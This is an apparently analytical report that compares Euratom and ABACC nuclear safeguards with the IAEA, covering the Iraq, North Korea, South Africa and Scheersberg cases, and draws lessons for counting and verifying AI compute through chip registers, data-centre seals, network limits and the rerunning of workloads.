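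The IAEA's total inspection effort fell by 60 per cent, from ten inspector-years to four, with an inspector-year defined in the 1973 agreement as 300 person-days. Some of the reduction came from the closure of two large facilities and the partial operation of the first mixed-oxide plant, so the German uranium plant is better evidence of the effect of cooperation. Effort there fell by 86 per cent, mainly because the IAEA made only the visits its own criteria required and sent one inspector to each interim visit. At the second mixed-oxide plant, the agencies expected new equipment to replace the continuous presence of inspectors and reduce the effort further, to 150 person-days. The IAEA used some of the time it saved to inspect the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

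These figures measure effort, not the chance of catching a diversion. Thorstensen and Chitumbo say that the IAEA still met its criteria and drew independent conclusions, but they were describing their own division's work. In June 1992, Blix told the IAEA's board that he would not accept any arrangement "tantamount to a delegation" of the IAEA's tasks.

Inspectors who share a job give up some independence from each other. Two inspectors who each miss a fault one time in five, for unrelated reasons, will both miss it only one time in 25 if they measure separately. If the second relies on the first one's reading, both will miss it one time in five. The quality checks and tamper-resistant cameras are meant to narrow this gap by letting an agency trust a measurement it did not make, provided it can tell whether anyone has interfered with the equipment.

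### ABACC and the Quadripartite Agreement

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement on 13 December 1991, the month ABACC's founding treaty took effect. The agreement came into force on 4 March 1994. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), resembles the European agreement in outline. ABACC keeps the central accounts and reports to the IAEA every month, and the IAEA verifies the findings of the common system with its own measurements.

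The two agreements differ in several ways that bear on independence:

- The 1991 protocol begins its list of principles with the need for ABACC and the IAEA "each to reach its own independent conclusions". The 1973 protocol opened with the aim of avoiding duplication.
- The IAEA does not have to work by observation wherever it can. The two agencies work jointly where feasible, and the agreed estimate of inspection effort is no longer described as a maximum.
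- ABACC sends the IAEA a report on every inspection it makes under the agreement.
- The agreement covers all nuclear activities in Argentina and Brazil, while the European one covers only peaceful ones.
- The Argentine and Brazilian governments sit on the liaison committee that reviews how much inspection each agency does. In Europe only the Commission and the IAEA have seats.

Most of these changes strengthen the IAEA's position, perhaps because its officials were already reviewing problems with duplication in Europe. The last one lets the inspected governments take part in a discussion that Euratom's members leave to the Commission. Argentina and Brazil also secured a promise that the IAEA would treat them and ABACC no less favourably than any comparable regional system, the obvious one being Euratom.

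The protocol's second principle is to coordinate the agencies' work and avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo said in 1996 that this conflicted with the first, which was "always very difficult in day-by-day life". He had seen five or six inspectors working in a very small laboratory that held only a few kilograms of material, possibly natural uranium. Each agency put its own seals on the same items. IAEA inspectors brought their own radiation analysers from Vienna and, citing independence, used ABACC's only after one of their own broke.

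Marzo thought 25 years of difficult dealings with Euratom had made the IAEA's operational staff reluctant to coordinate with anyone. He had an interest in saying so, and the IAEA had a real concern, because a badly calibrated or altered instrument could give both agencies false readings at once. His proposal that the IAEA use ABACC's analyser but calibrate it with its own reference standard was sensible, because independence depends much more on who controls the standard than on who owns the machine.

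ABACC drafted the first joint guidelines in February 1995, and the two agencies were still negotiating them when Marzo spoke. The guidelines were modest, and Marzo compared them to "water with sugar". Their main effect would be to let the agencies share electronic seals that both could read.

The agencies now also share accounting software and train inspectors together, and by 2009 they were discussing the upkeep of jointly owned equipment, according to NTI. ABACC has developed a quicker and less intrusive way to sample uranium gas at enrichment plants. The two agencies carried out 118 coordinated inspections in 2013 and 107 in 2014. These counts do not include the number of inspectors each agency sent, so it is unclear from them whether "one job, one person" has saved as much effort in South America as in Europe.

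The agreement requires the liaison committee, which oversees coordination, to meet at least once a year, but NTI lists its ninth meeting in June 2003 and its tenth in December 2008. A technical subcommittee met in September 2004. Coordination seems to have depended more on specialists than on the liaison committee.

### Whose word outsiders accept

A regional agency lets its members check one another, deals with the IAEA on their behalf, and can protect their secrets. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, for example, the IAEA can examine sensitive design documents at ABACC's offices without taking copies. Objections to particular IAEA inspectors also go through ABACC, although the IAEA's board can step in if repeated refusals hold up inspections.

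Outsiders gain a second set of inspections. The IAEA took part in about 60 per cent of Euratom's 1,167 visits in 2016, so roughly 470 took place without it. A state that wanted to cheat would have to deceive both agencies, or persuade one to stay silent and deceive the other. The IAEA gains accounts that the regional agency has already checked, along with equipment, laboratories and trained staff, but it has to negotiate its procedures with a partner that represents the inspected states. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought that the IAEA could extend elements of the European approach elsewhere only if its partner had the necessary technical capabilities.

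Outsiders have rarely accepted regional inspections alone. The United States conditionally accepted Euratom's in 1958, and Euratom inspected without the IAEA until the 1973 agreement took effect. Euratom is still the only international inspectorate at many civil sites in France. Suppliers of uranium to France presumably rely on its inspections there, but they do not need them to rule out a French weapons program, because France already has nuclear weapons.

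ABACC has been tested even less. It worked without the Quadripartite Agreement from December 1991 until March 1994, although older IAEA agreements covered some facilities. In 1992 and 1993 it made only 46 inspections and design visits, for a system that had 67 sites by 1996. Marzo was glad that Brazil's Congress took two years to approve the agreement, because the delay gave ABACC time to prepare. Argentina and Brazil were evidently content to rely on such a new agency for a while. Other countries did not have to decide whether to rely on it too, because both governments had already agreed to IAEA inspection.

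ABACC's best outside endorsement came in 2011 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. While tightening its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, the group recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes ABACC's inspections as a "strict model". However, the IAEA is a party to the agreement the suppliers endorsed, and they did not say that ABACC's inspections would have been enough without the IAEA's involvement. Foreign critics of the plant at Resende had also looked to the IAEA.

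In most of the world, the IAEA inspects without a regional agency. Its findings do not always settle disputes, as the one over Iraq in 2003 showed, but governments treat IAEA inspection as the minimum and regional inspection as an addition.

Outsiders will therefore believe a regional agency if they are friendly, helped to design the system and can respond if it fails. There is no good example of a suspicious rival accepting one without an outside check. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection even though Euratom's six members shared a common legal authority, so it would probably not have accepted a looser arrangement either. A bloc that inspected its own AI compute would have no global inspectorate to audit it. To convince states other than its friends, it would have to admit other outside auditors and let them take measurements that its members could not control.

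## Undeclared activity and the reliance on national intelligence

ABACC and Euratom deal mostly with declared nuclear material. A state that wanted a secret weapon might leave that material alone and build a second, undeclared supply. The search for such programmes has usually depended on evidence from outside the accounting system, much of it from the intelligence services of the great powers.

### What balanced books cannot show

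Accountancy can test whether a declaration is correct, but it is much weaker at testing whether the declaration is complete. Suppose a state declares a store of 110 kg of plutonium and inspectors measure exactly 110 kg, so the material unaccounted for is zero. If the same state secretly makes another 10 kg a year at an undeclared plant, that plutonium enters neither the books nor the measurements, and the result is still zero no matter how precise the instruments are.

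Sampling has the same limit. Inspectors who test 20 of 200 containers can calculate their chance of finding an empty one because they have a list of all 200. But an inspectorate cannot reliably estimate its chance of finding hidden centrifuges, since nobody has a list of every building where a state might put them.

Accountancy still makes undeclared activity harder to hide. If a state cannot take declared uranium without leaving a gap in its accounts, it has to mine or buy other uranium and process it separately, which costs more and creates more activity to detect. A declared plant can also retain traces of undeclared work.

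### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA inspected its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors correctly found that all the declared reactor fuel was in place. But Iraq was also enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets, and had developed them partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

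American intelligence had missed most of the programme too. When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually identified more than twenty.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, but they still had to know where to look. An Iraqi engineer who had fled told the Americans about the calutrons. American satellites photographed crews moving large metal discs, and the US government passed the locations to the IAEA. On 28 June 1991, at Fallujah, inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work nine days later. In September, a team found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office and spent four days in a car park refusing to hand them over.

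Even this unusually intrusive search missed Iraq's 1990 crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel and build one bomb. Iraq planned to do the work between IAEA visits. Four years of inspections had not uncovered the plan when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in August 1995, which forced Iraq to admit it.

### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, inspectors found the first strong evidence of undeclared activity themselves. In May 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and sampled its plutonium and waste.

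The samples could be dated because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485 × years since separation) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium from one operation should all be the same age, but the Yongbyon samples had several ages, which pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented.

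An American military laboratory analysed some of the samples, and American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold reprocessing waste, one of them covered with earth. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, showed the images to its governing board in February 1993 and asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, objecting that the IAEA was relying on a hostile state's intelligence. It then announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but without access to the waste they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had left out.

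### South Africa's disclosure

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in July 1991, and did not mention them when it declared its nuclear material that October. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that the country had built six weapons. Outsiders had suspected a programme for years. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American images confirmed the finding, and foreign pressure helped to stop the test.

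Neither inspections nor satellite images had shown how many weapons South Africa had made. After de Klerk's speech, the government opened its records and former weapons sites to the IAEA. Inspectors used years of operating logs from the enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, then compared that with the stock. When the stock appeared to fall short, they re-examined the plant's depleted waste. In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

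Of the three cases, this one best supports using accountancy to test whether a declaration is complete, but the conditions were exceptional. The state had already abandoned its weapons and admitted to having had them. It wanted outsiders to believe its account and had kept good records for inspectors to check.

### The false case against Iraq

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991. In October 2002 most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Iraq's efforts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, attracted particular attention, as did documents that appeared to show it had arranged to buy uranium from Niger.

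IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had made 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March 2003, when the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, addressed the Security Council. He reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that the Niger documents were forgeries. One letter, dated October 2000, was signed in the name of a minister who had left office in 1989. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

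Defectors were no more reliable. The engineer who defected in 1991 had told the truth about the calutrons, but an Iraqi whom German intelligence code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003.

The 2003 case supports having inspectors who can test intelligence more strongly than it supports doing without intelligence. The IAEA could dismiss the Niger claim because it had the documents, and it could check suspected sites because it had access. A bloc that received tips from one great power and had no inspectors of its own could do neither. It would also depend on what that power chose to share, and when, even if the intelligence was usually accurate.

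### The uranium that left Antwerp

In 1968, about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, disappeared while being shipped between two Euratom member states. A West German company, Asmara Chemie, bought it in Belgium and paid an Italian paint company, SAICA, a $12,000 advance for equipment to process it. Sending the cargo to Italy kept the sale inside the European Community, where it attracted less scrutiny than an export would have. According to Time's *Uranium*, a shell company incorporated in Liberia that August bought a freighter, the Scheersberg A, which left Antwerp for Genoa on 17 November. The 560 drums on board were labelled "plumbat", which suggested a lead compound.

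The ship docked at Iskenderun in Turkey on 2 December without its cargo. A few days after the ship sailed, Asmara had told SAICA that it was lost and that SAICA could keep the money. Investigators and journalists later concluded that the uranium had gone to Israel, which denied responsibility.

Euratom noticed the gap in its books about two months after the sailing, when it made a routine check with SAICA. It began an inquiry but had no police powers, Time reported, and after a few months it asked Western security services for help. West Germany opened an investigation and abruptly stopped it in 1969. Euratom had found the gap without a tip, but it needed national services to pursue the ship and the people behind it, and they did not recover the uranium.

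Yellowcake itself is "not bomb material", as an American expert told Time, but a reactor that runs on natural uranium can turn some of it into plutonium. If the cargo was uranium oxide, it held about 170 tonnes of uranium, 17 times the 10 tonnes that the IAEA now counts as a significant quantity of natural uranium. Two months would be well within the IAEA's present one-year detection goal for natural uranium, though by then the cargo had been gone for weeks.

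The public learned of the loss only in 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former counsel to a US Senate committee, described it at a conference. Insight's *The secrets of Israel's Bomb coup*, a newspaper extract from a book on the affair, reported that the European Commission had kept it secret for nine years out of embarrassment. That July, a British member of parliament asked whether any other material was missing from the Community (Hansard, 1977). The long silence gives outsiders reason to suspect a regional agency of withholding bad news.

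The effects of the loss are harder to identify. Euratom replaced its original reporting rules in 1976, but it needed new rules anyway for its 1973 agreement with the IAEA. Transit matching should now reveal a missing delivery sooner.

### Whether a regional agency has found a hidden programme

Neither ABACC nor Euratom is publicly known to have uncovered a secret weapons programme. Argentina and Brazil had both enriched uranium in secret, but their presidents disclosed it to each other years before ABACC existed, and a newspaper revealed the shafts at Cachimbo. France built its bomb openly, outside Euratom's control.

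There is also no known case of either agency missing a secret weapons programme that it should have found. The closest thing to a warning came in the late 1980s, when West German investigators looked into bribery and mislabelled waste drums at Transnuklear, a nuclear waste transport company. They did not establish that anyone had diverted material for weapons. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate* nevertheless reported that many experts considered Europe's bulk-handling plants, which process nuclear material as powder or liquid, a weak and poorly understood part of the safeguards system.

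Neither agency has the tools to search a whole country for undeclared activity. Euratom's inspectors can enter places where people work with nuclear material, but they first need some reason to think that such work happens there. ABACC has no explicit mandate to verify that undeclared activity is absent, although it has sometimes been given access when it asked.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

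The IAEA's standard agreements already required it to check that states' declarations were complete. It could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, as it did in North Korea, but such a request amounts to a public accusation. The model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, makes wider access routine.

| | Standard agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
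|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared facilities, and elsewhere by special inspection | Any place on a nuclear site, and other locations where the IAEA has a question to resolve |
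| Usual notice | One day or one week, depending on the plant | One day, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site |
| Environmental samples | Mainly in declared facilities | Also at other locations that the IAEA specifies |

This could have helped at Tuwaitha, where inspectors visiting the declared fuel could have asked, with two hours' notice, to enter the building next door and swab its surfaces for enriched uranium. It would have helped less at Iraq's remote calutron plants, because the IAEA would first have needed a reason to request access to those sites. The protocol lets inspectors gather more information themselves and follow up leads from others, but it does not let them search a country at will.

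All members of Euratom apply the Additional Protocol. Protocols for the 15 countries then in the European Union, including France and Britain, took effect on 30 April 2004. Later members have joined the arrangement or applied protocols of their own.

Argentina and Brazil have not accepted the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) list the Quadripartite Agreement among Brazil's safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol. At the 2026 conference to review the NPT, Argentina asked to add the word "voluntary" beside a reference to the protocol and proposed a paragraph recognising regional and bilateral verification.

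### The case for the protocol and Brazil's objections

The IAEA can draw a broader conclusion about states that have an Additional Protocol. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 182 states with comprehensive agreements, of which 137 also had a protocol. For 75 of those 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which includes a judgement that there was no undeclared material. Its conclusion for the other 45 states, among them Argentina and Brazil, could cover only what they had declared. The European Union's diplomatic service called the protocol "indispensable" for credible assurance about undeclared activity (EEAS, 2026). The broader conclusion does not follow immediately, however, and the IAEA was still evaluating 63 states that had a protocol in force.

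Foreign critics add that Brazil has more to explain than most countries because it enriches uranium, its navy plays a large part in the nuclear programme, and it plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine. ABACC gives Argentina some assurance about these activities, but it cannot give other countries the formal finding that the Additional Protocol makes possible.

Brazil replies that it has already accepted more inspection than other states without nuclear weapons, from both ABACC and the IAEA, and that its constitution bans non-peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Officials have also feared that wider access would expose centrifuge technology, as they did in the dispute at Resende. In Argentina, a group of academics and security specialists argued in 2016 that accepting the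 protocol unilaterally would end the system the two countries had built.

Brazil has also objected to the evidence the IAEA might use. When the IAEA proposed in 2013 to evaluate each state as a whole, using all available information, Brazil asked how the agency would treat information from third parties and keep subjective judgements out of its conclusions. The IAEA replied that the approach created no new legal duties, and Brazil's main concerns eased. Brazil's question was fair after 2003, since third parties include the intelligence services that had been wrong about Iraq.

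The objection about commercial secrets is weaker. Germany and the Netherlands host commercial centrifuge plants and accept the protocol, which lets a state restrict what inspectors see as long as they can still answer their question. The disarmament objection concerns fairness, and the nuclear-weapon states have done little to answer it, but accepting it would still leave no way to check for hidden plants. ABACC might be able to do this if the two governments gave it the right to verify that their declarations are complete, although outsiders would then have to trust its conclusions.

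### The suppliers' rule of 2011

The Nuclear Suppliers Group gave Argentina and Brazil partial relief in 2011. Its new rule allowed exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that had an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", were implementing suitable IAEA safeguards agreements that included a regional accounting arrangement. The rule did not name ABACC, but no other regional agency served states that needed the exception. Both countries belonged to the group, which works by consensus, so either could have blocked a stricter text.

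Brazil's foreign ministry welcomed the recognition of ABACC as an alternative criterion to the protocol. Jonas and colleagues read the words "pending this" as a hope that both countries would eventually conclude protocols or adopt their main elements. The group's chairman, Piet de Klerk, called the protocol the norm for such exports. The wording supports Jonas and colleagues and de Klerk, but it sets no deadline, so Argentina and Brazil have been able to wait for 15 years.

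An American deal with Saudi Arabia has since given them another argument. The civilian nuclear agreement, announced in July 2026, did not require the protocol or bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory'* (2026). American lawmakers had not yet approved it that November, when the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, welcomed it and told reporters that once nuclear power development began there, "we will be there", according to Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* (2026). It will be harder to persuade Brazil that the protocol is indispensable if the United States does not require it of Saudi Arabia.

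### Submarine fuel

The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered warships, so submarine fuel creates a legal, declared gap in inspection. A navy will not let inspectors board a submarine on patrol to count its uranium, and even the design of the fuel may be secret.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement provides for special procedures for nuclear propulsion. Brazil must tell the IAEA what the activity is and confirm that the material will not go into weapons while the procedures apply. The two sides then agree when the procedures start and end and what Brazil must report. Brazil stressed in a working paper published by the United Nations that the procedures apply only while the material is in use for propulsion, in a submarine or a prototype. Ordinary safeguards resume when the fuel returns to other nuclear work. No state has yet used such an arrangement, so Brazil's could set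 a precedent, including for the submarines Australia plans to acquire.

The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to begin the talks, and submitted a proposal in May 2022. That autumn the IAEA visited the relevant facilities and presented its ideas for checking the material without exposing secrets. Four more meetings followed between May 2023 and November 2024. In September 2024, Brazil supplied updated design information for a land-based prototype reactor, and IAEA and ABACC inspectors tested a procedure for visiting it while protecting sensitive details.

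The talks had sped up by November 2025 but had not produced an arrangement, according to Shimizu (2025) in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*. Any agreed text must go to the IAEA's board. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, supported that step but opposed any parallel process among governments because it thought this would expose technical decisions to political influence. Diplomats in Vienna told the newspaper Folha that approval would almost certainly require an additional protocol of some kind, The Rio Times reported.

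There is time to negotiate about the submarine itself, but the prototype on land will need fuel first. According to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026), the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and the navy wants another $194 million a year for it.

The IAEA's report shows how the protocol can help with a country that has not signed it, when that country's supplier has. In March 2024 the press reported that France would continue helping Brazil with the submarines. The IAEA followed this up without a tip from an intelligence service, by writing to France, which does have a protocol, to ask for any relevant information. France replied that it had been cooperating on the conventional parts since 2008 and would continue to report anything its protocol covered.

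### How far regional agencies have replaced intelligence

ABACC and Euratom have largely made great-power intelligence unnecessary for checking declared material. Argentine inspectors can measure the uranium in a Brazilian store and compare it with the books, so Argentina does not need American satellites for this. Euratom discovered through a routine inquiry that the uranium shipped on the Scheersberg A was missing.

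Nuclear inspection agencies have not replaced national intelligence in the search for undeclared activity. In Iraq, a defector and American satellites told inspectors where to look. In North Korea, inspectors' own samples showed that the country's declaration was false, but they relied on American images to locate the suspected waste. South Africa revealed its weapons itself. No regional agency has had to solve a comparable case, so there is little evidence about how ABACC or Euratom would perform without outside help.

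Neighbours have some sources of their own. A Brazilian diplomat judged that Pilcaniyeu could not enrich much uranium with its electricity supply, and specialists who have worked together for years may notice when a colleague disappears into secret work. Anyone can now buy satellite images of a kind that only the superpowers had in 1977. These sources could make a regional agency less dependent on Washington, but it would need analysts to study them and a clear right to visit the sites they identified. ABACC can only request some of those visits, and Argentina and Brazil have so far declined the protocol that would give the IAEA a firmer right to make them.

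## Counting and checking AI compute

High-end chips are better for an AI inspectorate to count than the other physical resources developers use, because the chips are much more specialised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity and water have so many other uses that tracking them would mean prying into unrelated businesses.

### Chips and nuclear material compared

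Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material because, like sealed fuel assemblies, they are whole items. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory.

A chip missing from the records is harder to find than missing plutonium, because it leaves no radiation or particles to detect. A building full of AI chips can look much like any other data centre from outside. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use, and about 500 data centres already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity when they wrote.

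Dual use is a more serious difference. Reactor fuel needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, which takes time and requires a plant and equipment that inspectors can watch. An AI chip can be switched from serving customers to training a prohibited model with only a change of software. Engineers might be able to design chips that run finished models but cannot usefully train new ones. Scher and Thiergart expected designing such chips to take at least two years and warned that it might be impossible against a skilled state.

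A fixed stock of chips also becomes more capable over time. The significant quantity for plutonium has been 8 kg for decades, but developers keep learning to train equally good models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Over the roughly three years Euratom took to replace its reporting rules, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of about 27.

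An agency would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring in more sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They think verification should concentrate on the newest systems, so that governments have time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap. This aim is more modest than the NPT's but more realistic for chips.

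### What periodic visits would miss

The time a training run takes depends on its size, the number of chips and their speed:

days needed = training FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip sustains in practice. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about half the estimate for GPT-4, and is the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At the H100's top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 per cent utilisation and 86,400 seconds in a day, the run needs about 289,000 chip-days. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same numerical precision, which cuts the total to about 129,000 chip-days.

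| Chip | Chip-days | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 289,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| B200 | 129,000 | 13 days | 129 days |

ABACC inspects each site about one and a half times a year on average, or once every 243 days. If visits came at that interval and the operator could not predict them, an inspector would have about a 12 per cent chance of arriving during the 29-day run and a 5 per cent chance of arriving during the 13-day one. An operator who knew the dates could schedule either run between visits. On 1,000 H100s, the run would last long enough to guarantee a visit, but on 1,000 B200s the chance of one would be about 53 per cent. To guarantee a visit during the 13-day run, inspectors would have to come about 28 times a year, 19 times as often as ABACC does.

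Even a well-timed visit might not help, because the inspector would see racks of working servers, as on any other day. ABACC can leave months between visits partly because diverted plutonium is still missing when its inspectors return. An illegal training run diverts computing time, so all the chips are still in their racks afterward, and a chip keeps no lasting record of what it ran last month.

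An AI inspectorate would therefore need continuous monitoring as well as visits, to confirm that the chips stayed in place and to record evidence of what they did. It would also need to review that evidence quickly. Even the IAEA's one-month detection goal for plutonium would be too slow, because by then the developer in this example could have finished its model and copied it elsewhere. Discovering the violation later might still deter cheating, but would not reverse what the developer had done.

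### The first inventory and the register

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start with methods that already exist. States would declare their AI data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would visit to check. This would be hard because manufacturers sold millions of chips before anyone was tracking them centrally.

Sales records can fill part of the gap. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use several years of records from chip manufacturers and distributors. International inspectors could check a sample, so companies would not have to hand over everything. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. The IAEA used South Africa's operating logs in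 much the same way.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced are traceable to the company that owns them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably are too, so a first inventory might miss about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total. If each were as fast as an H100, the missing chips would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, each able to complete the 10²⁵ run in a month. This would be a very poor starting inventory by the standards of nuclear accountancy, but it would slowly improve as old chips wore out and tracked ones replaced them.

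After the first count, the agency would keep a register of each chip's owner and location. Buyer and seller would both report every transfer so the agency could compare the two reports, as Euratom does with shipments of uranium. Baker and colleagues suggest following a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction and perhaps exempting people who own only a few. This chain of custody would catch dealers who sell to undeclared buyers, provided inspectors can match a chip to its record, which requires an identity number that is hard to fake.

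Chips could also help report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 km away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise another machine could reply in its place. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it was safe from a capable government and expected a dependable system to take two to four years. This method could show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to a nearby building.

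### Inspecting and sealing data centres

At a declared site, inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the chips' identity numbers against the register. If 1 per cent of the chips at a large site were missing or dummies, a sample of 300 would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would also compare the building with its declared plans to rule out hidden rooms, a practice Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear inspections.

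Between visits, inspectors could monitor the racks with cameras and the doors with guards or sensors. Data centres already use cameras for their own security, so operators would need to let inspectors share those cameras or install their own. Scher and Thiergart compare this to monitoring missile plants under arms control treaties, and estimate that an agency could set up most of it in less than two years.

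Seals are less useful in a data centre than in a uranium store, because a server can keep computing inside a sealed cabinet. Inspectors can use seals and cameras only to verify which hardware is present and how the operator has wired it.

The wiring can still rule out some uses. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates continually, whereas a chatbot's answer is only a small amount of text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing chips into pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and updates of two bytes per parameter, one full exchange would be 200 gigabytes and take about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link. A pod training alone would need more than six years to complete the 10²⁵ run with H100s, or nearly three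 with B200s.

Limiting the speed of network links is one of the more practical ideas for the near future, because inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But slow links would also hamper services that handle images or video. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with far less communication, so an agency might have to tighten the limit until it interfered with permitted work.

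### What the declared chips are doing

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four checks:

1. The declared work is what the operator says it is.
2. That work complies with the rules.
3. The declared data centres are doing no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips.

A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so three strong checks cannot make up for a weak fourth. How many checks an agency needs depends on what its members have promised. If they have agreed only to limit the number of chips they own, the agency needs only the last check.

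The framework has six layers, each of which could in principle perform all four checks. One layer is built into the chips. Two use separate devices, one to tap network cables and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

Security features inside the chips offer the clearest view of what the chips compute. A chip could run only approved system software and sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used. Some current chips have versions of these features, but the features have a poor security record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

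Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them purely for security. Sensors would support a form of accounting that resembles the formula for material unaccounted for:

unexplained compute = chip-days available − chip-days explained by checked work

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, or 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and the measurements leave 5 per cent of that unexplained. The operator could be hiding 15,000 chip-days a month. At that rate the 10²⁵ run would take 19 months at one site, but about one month if spread over 20 such sites. A small percentage error matters when the total is large, as it does at a plant that handles plutonium powder.

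Inspectors could check what a declared workload really was by rerunning part of it. The developer would hand over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen segments on a trusted computer and check whether the results match. This requires access to a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also fake records of a run that never took place, which inspectors would need further tests to detect.

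Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to solve that problem for two rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. The design relies on hashes, short codes computed from data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the data. The system would work as follows:

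1. Taps on the cables between a group of servers and the outside world compute hashes of all the traffic. Both the operator and the inspectorate receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The operator feeds that data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room has at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectorate trusts and one from a third party.
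4. Each set confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the work and tests whether it was allowed.
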